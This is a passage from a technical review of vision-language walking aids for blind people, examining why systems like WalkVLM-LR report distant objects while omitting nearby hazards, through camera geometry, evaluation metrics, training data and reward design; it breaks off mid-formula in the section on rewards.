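# Nearby hazards missed by vision-language walking aids for blind people

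## How blind people detect obstacles, and what a camera and language model add

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video and text as input and answers in text. Researchers are building VLMs into walking aids for blind people. The walker wears a camera, often on the chest or head, and the system speaks short messages about the path, such as "pedestrian at twelve o'clock". Developers call these messages reminders.

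A near hazard is an object or surface in the walking path that the person will reach within a few seconds, such as a bollard, a kerb, or a branch at face height. Some vision-language model (VLM) walking aids have described a distant or eye-catching object and left out a near hazard. The direct evidence is thin, resting on single examples. Judging it requires knowing what a blind walker already detects without a camera and at which points a VLM system can fail to report a hazard.

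### The white cane and the guide dog

About 253 million people had a visual impairment in 2015, and about 39 million of them were blind, according to *Wearable Travel Aids for Blind and Partially Sighted People* (Hersh, 2022). Despite decades of work on electronic devices, the long white cane and the guide dog remain the most common aids.

A cane user sweeps the cane from side to side in front of them, in time with their steps, so that the tip checks the ground where the next foot will land. *Multi-Point Laser Detection Device for Ground Hazards in Blind Mobility* (Berthe, Bogaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far ahead the tip reaches for a person 1.70 m tall with a 1.30 m cane held at 45 degrees. The distance is 1.30 m × cos 45°, or about 90 cm. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, that leaves 0.9 seconds to notice an obstacle and stop, which may be too little at the top of a staircase.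 *The Cost of Knowing* gives a similar range of around one metre, and *Technology-assisted white cane* gives 1.2 m.

The cane does not find everything within that range. Only the tip can detect a hole. The shaft can also hit an object that stands up from the ground, but less of the shaft can touch a lower object. In the simulation by Berthe and colleagues, the cane could miss a post 15 cm high and 13 cm wide in the path of the feet, and a hole 30 cm across could catch a toe even when the user swept perfectly. People rarely sweep perfectly. Earlier studies cited in the paper found a large mismatch between the ground the cane had checked and where the feet landed, among both blind users and blindfolded mobility instructors.

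The cane gives no warning of higher obstacles such as branches and signs. *In My Way* (2025), by the British charity the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), points out that the cane can also pass under a parked vehicle, so that the walker discovers the vehicle by walking into it. One person in RNIB's survey hit their head on the wing mirror of a van parked on the pavement. Moving bicycles and e-scooters are also hard to detect, because they are nearly silent and arrive from beyond the cane's reach.

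A guide dog avoids obstacles, stops for steps and refuses to go forward when it is unsafe, while the person chooses the route, according to The Seeing Eye's *Access & Advocacy*. The dog starts to change its line before it reaches an obstacle, and the handler often never learns what was there, whereas a cane user knows about obstacles because the cane hits them. A trainer interviewed for *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) said that someone can work with a dog for ten years and then find out about an obstacle it has been steering round all along.

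Dogs share the cane's weakness at head height. According to *Navigating Obstacles* (2023), a manual from the training school Pilot Dogs, dogs do not naturally look up while walking and are more likely to miss overhead obstacles than other kinds, especially in unfamiliar places. *Naturally Occurring Barriers* (2023), a manual from another school, Guiding Eyes for the Blind, calls them the hardest barriers for dogs to recognise consistently. Dogs mostly learn the locations of particular overhead obstacles. One dog that had walked around a low tree limb for years kept detouring after the town cut the limb down. Neither manual gives the distance at which a dog responds, so it can't be compared with the cane's 90 cm.

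### How often blind walkers are hurt

The most useful accident survey is still one from 2009, reported in Manduchi and Kurniawan's *Watch Your Head, Mind Your Step*. It covered 307 blind and legally blind adults, most of them in the United States, and two kinds of accident: hitting something at chest height or above, and tripping and falling. It excluded traffic accidents and collisions with moving people. Head-level accidents happened at least once a month to 13% of respondents, and 7% fell that often (results also published in the AER journal *Insight*, 2011). Most head-level accidents happened outdoors, and tree branches caused the majority of those. About 23% of head-level accidents had medical consequences, often stitches or dental work, as did 36% of falls.

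Two less expected findings are that guide dog users had about as many accidents as cane users, and that people with some remaining sight were twice as likely as people with none to hit their heads more than once a month (18% against 9%). The average of those percentages, weighted by group size, is 13%, so the headline figure seems to count only people who chose the top answer, "more often than once a month".

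The survey's sample leaned towards younger, experienced, independent travellers, and 38% used a guide dog, against about 2% of blind Americans in the 1990s. Later authors have also inflated the result. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey, together with a 2015 work, for the claim that about 40% of legally blind people have accidents or falls at least monthly. The survey's 13% and 7% add up to only 20%, even if nobody belonged to both groups.

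Newer surveys use broader questions and have produced higher figures. In an online RNIB survey in February 2025, 34% of 1,197 respondents had collided with a street obstacle in the previous three months. Overhanging greenery and movable obstructions caused injuries most often, and 11% of those injured in that period needed hospital treatment. In another RNIB survey, which is undated, 82% had collided with an obstacle over three months. *Obstacles on footpaths* (Avondhu Press, 2025) reports a survey by the charity Vision Ireland in which almost 60% of 281 people in Ireland had at some time been injured by an obstacle on a footpath. The difference between RNIB's two results on much the same question suggests that the figure depends heavily on who answers, so I would not use any of these figures as a rate for blind people in general. The newer surveys do agree with the older one on what people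 hit, which is largely obstacles that the cane and the dog miss.

### From camera frame to spoken reminder

A camera might cover some of those gaps. It can detect branches and objects beyond the reach of a cane, and a language model can identify them. But it does not replace touch. *Blindness and the Reliability of Downwards Sensors to Avoid Obstacles* found that people who used an electronic sensor in place of a cane detected steps, kerbs and holes inconsistently.

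*Walk Well* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the parts fit together in WalkVLM, a system from the Chinese company Tencent.

1. The system takes two frames a second from the video.
2. An object detector marks objects in the frame and their positions. A filter then keeps some of them, going by their size and by how confident the detector is.
3. A visual encoder converts the frame into image tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent parts of the picture. A further component puts these into a form that the language model can process alongside words.
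4. The language model first notes general facts such as the type of place, the weather and the traffic. It then summarises the scene, and from that it writes a short reminder. In the training examples, directions are clock positions and distances are steps.
5. A speech synthesiser, in a finished aid, reads the reminder aloud.

A smaller network controls when the language model runs. It uses recent frames and its own earlier decisions to estimate the level of danger, then triggers a reminder or stays silent. Without it, the walker would repeatedly hear nearly identical messages. Constant speech is also hazardous because blind walkers depend on hearing traffic and echoes.

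Nothing in this sequence measures distance. The language model has to infer distances from an ordinary colour picture, and it may not mention the closest object first, because the order depends on what it learned in training. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog that uses a depth sensor to determine which object is urgent and a VLM only to identify and locate it. The sensor monitors the area directly ahead. When the nearest point comes within a set distance, the system sends one frame to the VLM with a prompt stating that an obstacle is very close and asking what and where it is.

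The system also takes time to capture, process and describe a hazard. At two frames a second, it may take half a second to capture a new object. Saying "pedestrian at twelve o'clock" takes about 1.6 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Someone walking at 1 m/s covers about 2.1 m during these two delays, not counting the time for computation.

### What the frame leaves out

The camera's position limits the system before any model is involved. Take a camera at height h above level ground, tilted down by an angle t, with a vertical field of view v. The lower edge of the picture meets the ground at a distance

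d = h / tan(t + v/2).

Suppose a camera is held level 1.3 m above the ground, roughly chest height, and has a 60-degree vertical view. Anything lying flat on the ground closer than 1.3 / tan 30° = 2.25 m is out of view. A taller object stays in view a little longer, with the top of a 15 cm post leaving the picture at about 2 m. The cane reaches 0.9 m, so neither the cane nor the camera covers the roughly 1.35 m of ground in between.

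Tilting the camera down shrinks the strip but also lowers the upper edge of the picture. The table shows the result for the same camera, with a branch 1.7 m above the ground as the head-height hazard.

| Downward tilt | Nearest ground in view | Branch at 1.7 m is in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.25 m | beyond 0.7 m |
| 15° | 1.30 m | beyond 1.5 m |
| 30° | 0.75 m | never |
| 45° | 0.35 m | never |

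To close the gap between the cane's reach and the nearest visible ground, the camera must tilt down about 25 degrees, but the branch then leaves the view while it is still nearly 5 m away. Hersh describes a spectacle-mounted obstacle detector with its camera tilted down about 45 degrees. That tilt suits kerbs but is of little use for branches, though the exact distances differ because the camera is mounted higher. The camera can also easily end up tilted upward. If a phone on a chest strap leans back by 10 degrees, the nearest visible ground moves out to 3.6 m.

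The lens matters as much as the tilt. The people who recorded WalkVLM's own footage wore cameras at chest level with focal lengths of 13, 20 and 26 mm. If those are the 35 mm equivalents that phone makers quote, and the picture was in landscape format, the vertical field of view was about 76 degrees with the widest lens and about 43 degrees with the narrowest. In a level camera 1.3 m above the ground, the nearest visible ground would be 1.7 m ahead with the widest lens and 3.3 m ahead with the narrowest.

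Liu and colleagues found that a camera worn at the user's neck captured a lamp hanging at head height but missed a cabinet on the floor, while the camera on the robot dog captured the obstacles on the floor but missed the lamp. When users bent down to follow the robot more closely, the neck camera pointed at the ground and missed hanging obstacles too.

An object that has left the camera's view was usually visible a moment earlier, so a system that keeps earlier frames can still warn about it. WalkVLM uses the current frame and three earlier ones, which go back 1.5 seconds at two frames a second. If a person walking at 1 m/s had a level camera that lost sight of a kerb at 2.25 m, the kerb would stay in those frames until the person was 0.75 m away. Earlier frames do not help with a hazard that first appears at close range, such as when the walker turns a corner or someone opens a door.

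### Four ways a near hazard goes unreported

One reason a warning can fail is that the hazard is outside the picture, as above. Fixing this requires a wider lens, another angle or a second camera, because no improvement to the model will help.

Perception fails when the hazard is in the picture but the system does not recognise it. A grey bollard can blend into grey paving, and a hole may look like a shadow. In WalkVLM, the size and confidence filter could also discard a small object that the detector had found, although the image tokens would still contain some information about it.

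The system can also recognise the hazard but leave it out of the reminder and mention something else, perhaps a car further down the road.

Finally, the user may hear about the hazard too late, either because the reminder lists two less urgent objects first or because the timing network triggers the reminder after a long delay.

Leaving a hazard out and mentioning it too late are the only errors that come from poor prioritization. A late warning can also come from a slow processor, which delays every message equally.

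It is hard to tell whether a model failed to recognise a hazard or recognised it and left it out, because the reminder omits the obstacle in both cases. One check is to give the model the same frame and ask directly what is in the path. If it names the obstacle, and does not invent one in comparable frames where the path is clear, it probably recognised the hazard but gave it too low a priority. Without such a check, either explanation could fit the example published for WalkVLM-LR, a successor to WalkVLM that mentioned a distant car and not the obstacle ahead.

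## The WalkVLM-LR case: a distant car reported, the obstacle ahead left out

The example of the distant car comes from the appendix to *Less Redundancy*. In that paper, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) presented WalkVLM-LR, a walking aid from Tencent designed to talk less than its predecessor. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a general-purpose VLM with 2 billion parameters, to write short reminders, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for one input and reinforces those with above-average reward. As in WalkVLM, a separate component decides when the model speaks.

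### What the headline scores measure

Li and colleagues trained and tested the model on the Walking Awareness Dataset (WAD), the collection of street videos and reminders behind WalkVLM. They compared the model with eight small models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on WAD and eight others, mostly larger, that had no such training.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Keyword density | GPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
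| WalkVLM-LR | 0.406 | 0.576 | 0.776 |
| Best fine-tuned baseline on each score | 0.393 (Kimi-VL) | 0.459 (Kimi-VL) | 0.755 (DeepSeek-VL2) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 0.390 | 0.447 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, not fine-tuned | 0.079 | 0.293 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 0.087 | 0.263 | none given |

WalkVLM-LR came first on all three metrics, though it led by only 0.013 in ROUGE-L. Its clearest lead was in keyword density, which closely resembles one of the rewards used to train it.

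ROUGE-L compares an output with the reference reminder, the human-approved message for that scene. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps, then combines the fraction of the output that matches with the fraction of the reference that matches. Suppose the reference is "bicycle at twelve o'clock, car at ten o'clock", and the bicycle is two steps away while the car is across the road. One model answers "car at ten o'clock" and another answers "bicycle at twelve o'clock". Both score 0.67, because each whole output matches half of the reference. A third model answers "a bike straight ahead", which is the warning the walker needs, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

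Keyword density has the same weakness. Li and colleagues extract keywords from the reference, add close synonyms, and count how often these occur in the output, with "car" and "bicycle" counting equally. For the GPT score, a GPT model grades the output and the reference for fluency and conciseness, and the ratio of the two grades can be calculated without the image. A fourth measure compares the predicted danger levels with human labels, and WalkVLM-LR scored 0.670 on it, compared with 0.505 for WalkVLM. This measure concerns when to speak, so a model could score well on it and still name the wrong object.

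If the reference mentions a near hazard, leaving it out lowers the first two scores, but no more than leaving out a parked car on the far pavement would.

The larger models' low scores also call for some caution. *ForeSightGuide* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a walking aid from Wuhan University of Technology, used the same test set. Fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on WAD raised its ROUGE-L from 0.089 to 0.398, but a measure of similarity in meaning rose much less, from 0.485 to 0.598. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned in the same way, did worse than Qwen2-VL-7B on WAD but better on a separate set of scenes. Much of a high ROUGE-L on WAD therefore seems to come from learning how WAD's reminders are worded.

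### Three failures in the appendix

Li and colleagues went through cases in which WalkVLM-LR did badly and described three recurring problems, with one example of each. (The caption under the examples names WalkVLM, the predecessor, but the text attributes them to WalkVLM-LR.)

In the first example, the walker had to avoid pedestrians at eleven, twelve and one o'clock. The reminder mentioned only one pedestrian, at two o'clock. Clock positions are 30 degrees apart, so even if the message referred to the person at one o'clock, the direction was 30 degrees out, and the person straight ahead was left out. A walker who trusted the message might step left to make room, towards the person at eleven o'clock. This example doesn't suggest a preference for distant objects.

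In the second example, the night scene, the reminder mentioned a car to the left and a bicycle to the right, then advised the walker to "continue straight to avoid any obstacles", although there were obstacles in the path. Li and colleagues describe those obstacles only as nearby and call the car distant, but do not give the bicycle's distance. The advice makes this the most dangerous of the three messages, because the walker would hear that it was safe to keep going, rather than just hearing nothing about the path.

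In the third, cluttered scene, the model produced a 35-word reminder about parked bicycles. It placed them in the background, singled out one as closer, and then recommended keeping a safe distance from them because they were far away. It left out a pedestrian approaching from directly ahead. Li and colleagues treat this as wordiness, but it also fits the pattern of the night scene, since the model described the background instead of the hazard in the user's path.

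The main text of the paper gives a very different impression. In a comparison of several models' outputs for one scene, it says that other VLMs focus on distant objects while WalkVLM-LR "prioritizes immediate surroundings". Both accounts could be true, since the model may mention close objects more often than the other models do and still miss them in the dark. But the favourable claim also rests on one illustrated scene, and nobody counted how often either kind of output occurred.

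### What the diagnosis rests on

Li and colleagues attribute the night-time failure to a limitation in "spatial attention prioritization", by which they mean that the model gives too much weight to distant, eye-catching objects and too little to close ones that matter for safety. In the same passage, however, they write that the model failed both to detect and to report the nearby obstacles. If it never detected them, it could not have prioritised them. They suggest addressing both possible causes by improving close-range detection and adding a mechanism that puts imminent threats first.

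The obstacles were evidently visible in the frame, so the camera's field of view does not explain the omission. The example does not otherwise show the cause, and the WalkVLM-LR paper does not report whether the model was asked directly what was in the path.

They also did not measure attention, which in a model of this kind is a set of weights that control how much each token draws on the others. They inferred the diagnosis from the model's output. One way to test it would be to blank out the car and run the model again. If the obstacle then appeared in the reminder, the car had probably caused the omission. If the obstacle was still missing, poor recognition would be the more likely cause.

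ForeSightGuide, by Wang and colleagues, takes a similar approach, masking objects it has classed as harmless before the image reaches the VLM. With the mask, semantic similarity between outputs and references rose from 0.682 to 0.749. Wang and colleagues did not report whether the model named more nearby hazards with the mask, so the result is at best suggestive evidence that masking helps with them.

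Darkness is another possible cause. A car at night can have lights or reflective surfaces, while an obstacle on an unlit path may be little more than a dark patch. Li and colleagues describe the distant objects as more visually salient, so distance and visibility changed together in their example. They would have needed to test the same obstacle photographed by day, or a scene with a bright object nearby and a dull one far away, to separate the two, but they did neither.

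Image resolution could also matter, but only for some obstacles. WalkVLM-LR was trained on images capped at 401,408 pixels, compared with 1,003,520 for the fine-tuned baselines. A 16:9 picture at the lower cap is about 845 by 475 pixels. With a 60-degree vertical field of view, a post 10 cm wide at 2 m would then be 21 pixels across, and a car 1.8 m wide at 20 m would be 37. Qwen2-VL turns each block of 28 by 28 pixels into one image token, so the post would be narrower than a single block. At the higher cap, it would be about 33 pixels across.

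Low resolution is a poor explanation for missing a van parked two metres away, because the van fills much of the picture at either setting. It is a better explanation for missing a thin post or a low chain. The published resolution caps apply to training, and Li and colleagues do not compare the same model at both resolutions.

The largest gap in the WalkVLM-LR paper is that it calls the problems recurring without reporting how often they occur. A count would have been feasible, since WAD's test set has 1,007 reminders. It would need frames that contain both a near hazard and a distant object. Let b be the number of these frames in which the reminder names only the distant object, and c the number in which it names only the near one. A model that dropped objects at random would produce similar values of b and c, whereas distance bias would make b clearly larger. The published examples provide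 perhaps two cases for b and one for c.

### The user study and the hard scenes

Li and colleagues asked seven volunteers to compare reminders from three models: WalkVLM-LR, the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, and the same Qwen model without fine-tuning. The volunteers judged frames taken every two seconds from three videos, which showed a pedestrian walkway at night, a park by day and a street by day. For each frame, they chose the most informative, the most accurate and the most redundant output. They chose WalkVLM-LR most often as informative and accurate, by a clear margin, and least often as redundant.

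The authors do not describe any of the volunteers as blind, and comparing a reminder with a still picture requires sight. Frames two seconds apart in one video show much the same place, so the study covers three settings regardless of the number of frames. More importantly for distance bias, the volunteers chose the best of three reminders, so if all three left out a bollard, one would still win on accuracy. One of the videos was shot at night, and its results might have helped explain the failure in the appendix, but the authors combined the votes from all three videos.

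They also tested the models on a harder subset of WAD, made up of the test frames that Qwen2-VL-72B rated high risk. It rated each frame low, medium or high risk based on visual complexity, movement, lighting and possible hazards. On the high-risk frames, WalkVLM-LR's ROUGE-L fell from 0.406 to 0.214, its keyword density from 0.576 to 0.312 and its GPT score from 0.776 to 0.568. It lost a smaller share of its ROUGE-L than the other small models, which lost more than half.

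Qwen2-VL-72B is a weak choice of grader because it belongs to the same family as the model under test, and the paper does not report checking its grades against human ones. If it missed an obstacle on a dark path, it could grade the frame as low risk, which would exclude the frame from the hard set. The set may therefore contain too few of the scenes that would reveal missed obstacles. The grade also combines darkness, crowding and danger into one letter, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the fall in scores.

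### Later counts of missed hazards

Three papers from 2026 come closer to a rate, although none of them tested WalkVLM-LR's reminders for distance bias.

Wang and colleagues counted important obstacles that models left out, along with redundant alerts, in 107 samples from their own scenes.

| Model | Important obstacles missed | Redundant alerts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 186 |
| ForeSightGuide | 12 | 32 |
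| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42 | 190 |

These counts come without the total number of important obstacles, so they cannot be used to calculate recall, the share of hazards present that a system reports. The misses are not sorted by distance either. The comparison is still useful for assessing a model trained to be brief. GPT-5.5 missed only 6 obstacles but produced 1.74 redundant alerts per message. ForeSightGuide produced 83% fewer redundant alerts and missed 12 obstacles, though that difference in misses is small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-8B was wordy and still missed many obstacles, so a long message does not guarantee that the important object is mentioned.

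*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nanjing University, has 761 videos, 530 of them from visually impaired people. It counts most obstacles as near enough for an alert when they come within about 1.5 to 2 m ahead of the walker and half a metre to either side. Nine open models that do not natively process live video raised an alert at the right time for 16.6% to 39.6% of obstacles. This first stage tests only whether the model would speak, not what it would say.

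High recall can also be misleading. LiveCC, a model built for live video, reached 71.7% recall on obstacles because it produced output almost continuously, and its combined score for timing and content was 2.9 out of 100. GPT-5 had the best combined score on obstacles, at 18.9. A further test removed the timing problem by giving the nine open models the 32 frames just before each alert was due. Their obstacle descriptions scored between 13.7 and 40.8.

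That last result suggests that poor timing is only part of the problem. But a description also loses marks for giving the wrong type of object, position or instruction, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model left out a hazard. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the same models mentioned distant objects, so VIABench shows that hazard reporting is weak in general but not whether the models favour things further away.

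The third paper, *Small yet Assistive* (Choudhary, Raj and colleagues, 2026), describes Smol-VL-BLV, a model with about 500 million parameters for low-vision users. It reports that 96% of the model's descriptions contained words for obstacles and 5% contained words for changes in level, such as steps. These percentages come from keyword searches, so neither is a detection rate. A description of a flat room can correctly omit steps, and a description can include the word "obstacle" but miss the obstacle that matters. The paper attributes the 5% figure to a shortage of stairs and kerbs in the training videos.

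### How far the walker gets before the message ends

A correct reminder also has to arrive in time. Li and colleagues want WalkVLM-LR to run on phones and smart glasses, and they published its decoding speed (how fast it produces text) on several machines. The table shows how long it takes to produce 20 and 35 tokens, which are words or parts of words, at those speeds. Someone walking at 1 m/s covers one metre for each second in the table.

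| Machine | Tokens per second | 20 tokens | 35 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server processor, uncompressed model | 35.29 | 0.57 s | 0.99 s |
| MacBook Pro M4, compressed model | 71.73 | 0.28 s | 0.49 s |
| Mac Mini M4 Pro, compressed model | 5.5 | 3.6 s | 6.4 s |

On the slowest machine, a walker would cover 3.6 m, about four times the reach of a cane, while the model wrote a 20-token reminder. The paper attributes the slow result to weaker hardware. That is doubtful, because the M4 Pro is more powerful than the M4 but ran the model thirteen times slower, which looks more like a software problem. The 5.5 figure is best read as an example of how much a bad set-up can slow the model.

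Li and colleagues estimate that a good set-up would respond within one to two seconds if messages stay under 20 tokens. Two of their three failure examples exceed that limit, since the night-time reminder has 24 words, the one about bicycles has 35, and each word takes at least one token. Speech then adds far more delay than decoding. At 150 words a minute, the night-time reminder lasts 9.6 seconds, and the advice to continue straight begins after 7.2 seconds. If the nearby obstacle had come third in the list, the walker would probably have reached it before hearing about it. The bicycle message lasts 14 seconds. If the approaching pedestrian was also walking at 1 m/s, the two would have come 28 m closer by the end of it.

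Decoding speed also excludes the time the model spends processing the picture and the prompt before it produces the first word. Choudhary and colleagues timed both stages for Smol-VL-BLV, which is about a quarter of WalkVLM-LR's size. On a Mac, the first word took 1.95 seconds and the rest of the description took 0.46. On a Samsung Galaxy A55, a mid-range phone, the first word took 25.1 seconds and the rest took 1.4. The phone ran the model on its main processor because the software could not use its graphics chip, so better support might cut the delay considerably. As tested, the phone needed 27.1 seconds per frame, in which someone walking at 1 m/s would cover 27 m.

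## How the training data and rewards can favour distant objects

The published example does not show why WalkVLM-LR reported the car and missed the obstacle, but the cause may lie in its training. The base model, Qwen2-VL, first learned from pictures paired with text. Li and colleagues then trained it on the reminders in WAD, using formulas that scored its attempts. The text, the reminders and the formulas could each have led the model to favour distant objects.

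### What people leave out of captions

Li and colleagues argue that vision-language models learn from captions to describe everything in a picture, and that fine-tuning on reminders does not fully stop this. Their claim concerns the length of the descriptions rather than the distance of the objects described. The two works they cite for it also provide weak support, since one is about satellite images and the other is about removing layers from language models.

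Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined reporting bias, the tendency of people describing a picture to leave out whatever seems obvious or unasked for. Someone captioning a photo of a cat beside a dog, for example, will usually write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left. The researchers searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, for spatial phrases such as "left of", then checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions describe where one thing is relative to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

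Researchers had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, 8 of the 100 captions contained spatial language. With the instructions from PixMo, which told people to mention the positions of objects, 21 did. Asking for one kind of information did not lead people to include other kinds. Almost nobody wrote about what came before or after the moment in the picture unless the instructions mentioned it.

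Adding the missing information to the training data helps modestly. When Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on data in which 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7.

The spatial test covered "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", with two household objects in each photograph, so none of this evidence concerns distance directly. Qwen2-VL-7B, a larger relative of WalkVLM-LR's base model, scored 98.3% on the test, so a model can handle simple spatial relations even when captions describing them are rare in its training data. A model can also locate every object correctly and still mention them in an unhelpful order.

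*CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing which objects a model puts first. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, and many VLMs process pictures with this kind of encoder. The researchers rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones, then checked which object the encoder's summary of the scene most resembled. For OpenAI's CLIP, it was the large object 65% of the time, compared with 25% if each object were equally likely. On real photographs, the figure was 43%. In a sample of 200,000 LAION images, the largest object also tended to be mentioned early in the caption.

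A preference for objects that fill more of the picture would often favour near objects over distant ones. A bollard 10 cm wide and 1 m tall, seen from 2 m away, fills nearly four times as much of the picture as the front of a car 20 m away. A post of the same width but only 15 cm high, also 2 m away, fills little more than half as much as the car, so the preference would favour the car. This bias could help explain why a model misses low or thin obstacles, but it would make the model more likely to notice most other nearby obstacles.

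A bias towards salient objects fits the night scene better. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) argues that training on short captions biases CLIP towards simple descriptions of salient objects. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) gives examples in which a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates the image and CLIP, given the query "person", barely responds to the person in it. A car at night may stand out in the same way while an unlit obstacle does not. But these findings are about CLIP, and none of the experiments varied distance while keeping salience the same.

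### Who wrote the reminders

The second stage of training used WAD, a dataset of 12,000 annotated video clips. Yuan and colleagues report a total of about 13 hours, though their breakdown by city adds up to nearly 16. A 13-hour total would mean roughly four seconds a clip if the clips do not overlap. The annotators recorded about 20% of the footage. The rest came from YouTube, and the paper credits a travel channel for it.

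The people who filmed this footage could presumably see, and a sighted person steers round a bollard from several metres away, taking the camera with them. Close obstacles in the middle of the path are therefore probably rarer in the footage than on a blind person's walk, although the paper gives no count.

To find out what a walker needs to hear, Yuan and colleagues ran trials with pairs of people. One wore an eye mask and walked in front, while the other followed behind and gave directions. From recordings of these trials, they derived six types of reminder:

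- a stationary obstacle on the route
- an intersection or turn
- how wide or clear the road is
- an oncoming person or vehicle
- drifting off the road
- a landmark, such as a sign or traffic light

They then asked visually impaired people whether the categories suited walking, and 88% of the 34 valid responses were positive or fairly positive. The survey did not cover which of several obstacles a reminder should name first.

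Nine annotators watched the videos, marked the moments when a reminder was due, and wrote a concise message giving the obstacle's position. The paper describes no rule for choosing among obstacles or ordering them. Given what Kamath and colleagues found about instructions, annotators who are not asked to put the nearest hazard first may do so only when it seems natural.

A language model then rewrote the messages in a standard form, following a prompt to cut repetition and keep clock positions and step counts. People checked the results.

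These reminders have influenced more than Tencent's models. Wang and colleagues built their own test set of 140 clips for ForeSightGuide by having GPT-5.4 draft annotations in WAD's style, then correcting them by hand.

### Distance in steps

WAD records distance only in words. Annotators gave it in steps "on a scale of 5", which probably means rounding to the nearest five, since the published samples mention 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 steps. If a step is 0.7 m, five steps is 3.5 m. A post one stride away and a post 3.5 m away could then both be labelled "five steps ahead", although the cane user is about to hit the first and has several seconds to avoid the second.

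Many reminders give no distance. In six published samples that pair a scene summary with a reference reminder, only one reminder includes a number of steps. By contrast, *mmWalk* (2025), a dataset of simulated walks, includes depth images as well as ordinary ones.

WAD also includes boxes around objects in its pictures, drawn by an automatic detector called Detic. People deleted some of the false detections, but the paper does not mention adding objects that Detic missed. The published list of detected categories includes taillights, shoes and pirate flags, but no kerb, step, hole, bollard or tree branch. Detic might label a bollard as a pole, which is on the list, but it has no obvious label for a kerb or a hole.

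### Reference reminders that omit something close

Three of the six samples leave out something that the scene summary places close by or ahead.

The clearest case is a narrow pavement in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. The summary describes a billboard in front as "about to be hit". The reminder omits the billboard. It begins with pedestrians passing at eleven o'clock, then mentions telegraph poles and electric boxes about five steps in front.

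The project page by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, *Aid Visually Impaired People Walking by Vision Language Model*, has another sample. Its summary lists a downward step on the left, but the reminder mentions only a car at eleven o'clock and a sign at one o'clock. (The summary puts the sign at two o'clock.) On a conference poster by Yuan and colleagues, a summary lists a rubbish bin ahead, but the reminder warns only of a car passing at one o'clock.

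There may be good reasons for these omissions. A summary covers a whole clip and a reminder covers one moment, so the camera may already have passed the billboard. The step may be outside the walker's path, and the summary gives no distance for the bin. Other annotations put a near hazard first, including a warning about a glass wall in front and one that begins "almost hit the wall". The six samples were chosen for display, so they can't show how common omissions are in the other 12,000 clips.

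A model could learn to leave out nearby hazards if its training data leaves them out. If a reference description omits a nearby step, a model that reproduces the description perfectly also omits it. A model that mentions the step matches the reference less closely and tends to score lower.

### WalkVLM describes the scene before it warns

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues presented the first system trained on this data in *WalkVLM* (2025), a paper at the computer vision conference ICCV. The system is built on MiniCPM-V 2.6, a VLM with 8 billion parameters.

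WalkVLM describes the setting and the whole scene before it writes the reminder, which is the only part the walker needs to hear. The summary of the scene with the downward step is about 80 words long. The much smaller WalkVLM-LR writes 35 tokens a second on a server processor, and at that speed a model would need at least 2.3 seconds to write the summary before it began the warning.

Most of WalkVLM's gain in ROUGE-L seems to come from learning WAD's reminders. Ordinary fine-tuning on WAD raised MiniCPM-V 2.6's score from 0.064 to 0.170, only 0.003 below the full WalkVLM system. Yuan and colleagues credit the stepwise approach with most of the system's performance, because removing it lowered the score from 0.173 to 0.066. This is hard to believe, since the version without the steps then scored about the same as a model that had never seen WAD. Whether the steps help the model notice near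 hazards is unknown, because none of these scores measures that.

The network that controls the timing outputs one of three danger levels, and a high one triggers the language model.

Three people with different degrees of visual impairment walked a route with and without WalkVLM while a helper gave reminders when necessary. The helper gave 24, 22 and 28 reminders with WalkVLM, and 35, 33 and 37 without it. Everyone walked with WalkVLM first, so knowing the route would have favoured the walk without it, which makes the improvement more convincing. The paper does not break down the reminders still needed with WalkVLM by what it had missed.

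Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that WalkVLM has "a weak ability to prioritize events" and has trouble identifying the most urgent one. They propose a separate model to rank events by priority. WalkVLM's successor, WalkVLM-LR, instead focused on making reminders shorter.

### The four rewards

In GRPO, each reminder that the model writes for an image receives a reward r. In the usual version, training then raises or lowers the probability of a reminder according to its advantage:

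A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Li and colleagues use four rewards, which they call simplicity, fluency, accuracy and keywords. They do not state how much weight each one has.

The simplicity reward depends only on length:

R_simplicity = r_max − ((L − L₀) / L₀)²

Here L is the length of the reminder, L₀ is the ideal length and r_max is the highest possible reward. The paper gives no value for L₀. If L₀ were 15 words, a rambling 27-word reminder and the three-word warning "Stop, box ahead" would each lose 0.64. The formula is meant to discourage messages that omit essential information, but it also penalises a short, urgent warning.

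The fluency reward combines variety with predictability:

R_fluency = D / (D + PPL), where PPL = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(xᵢ))

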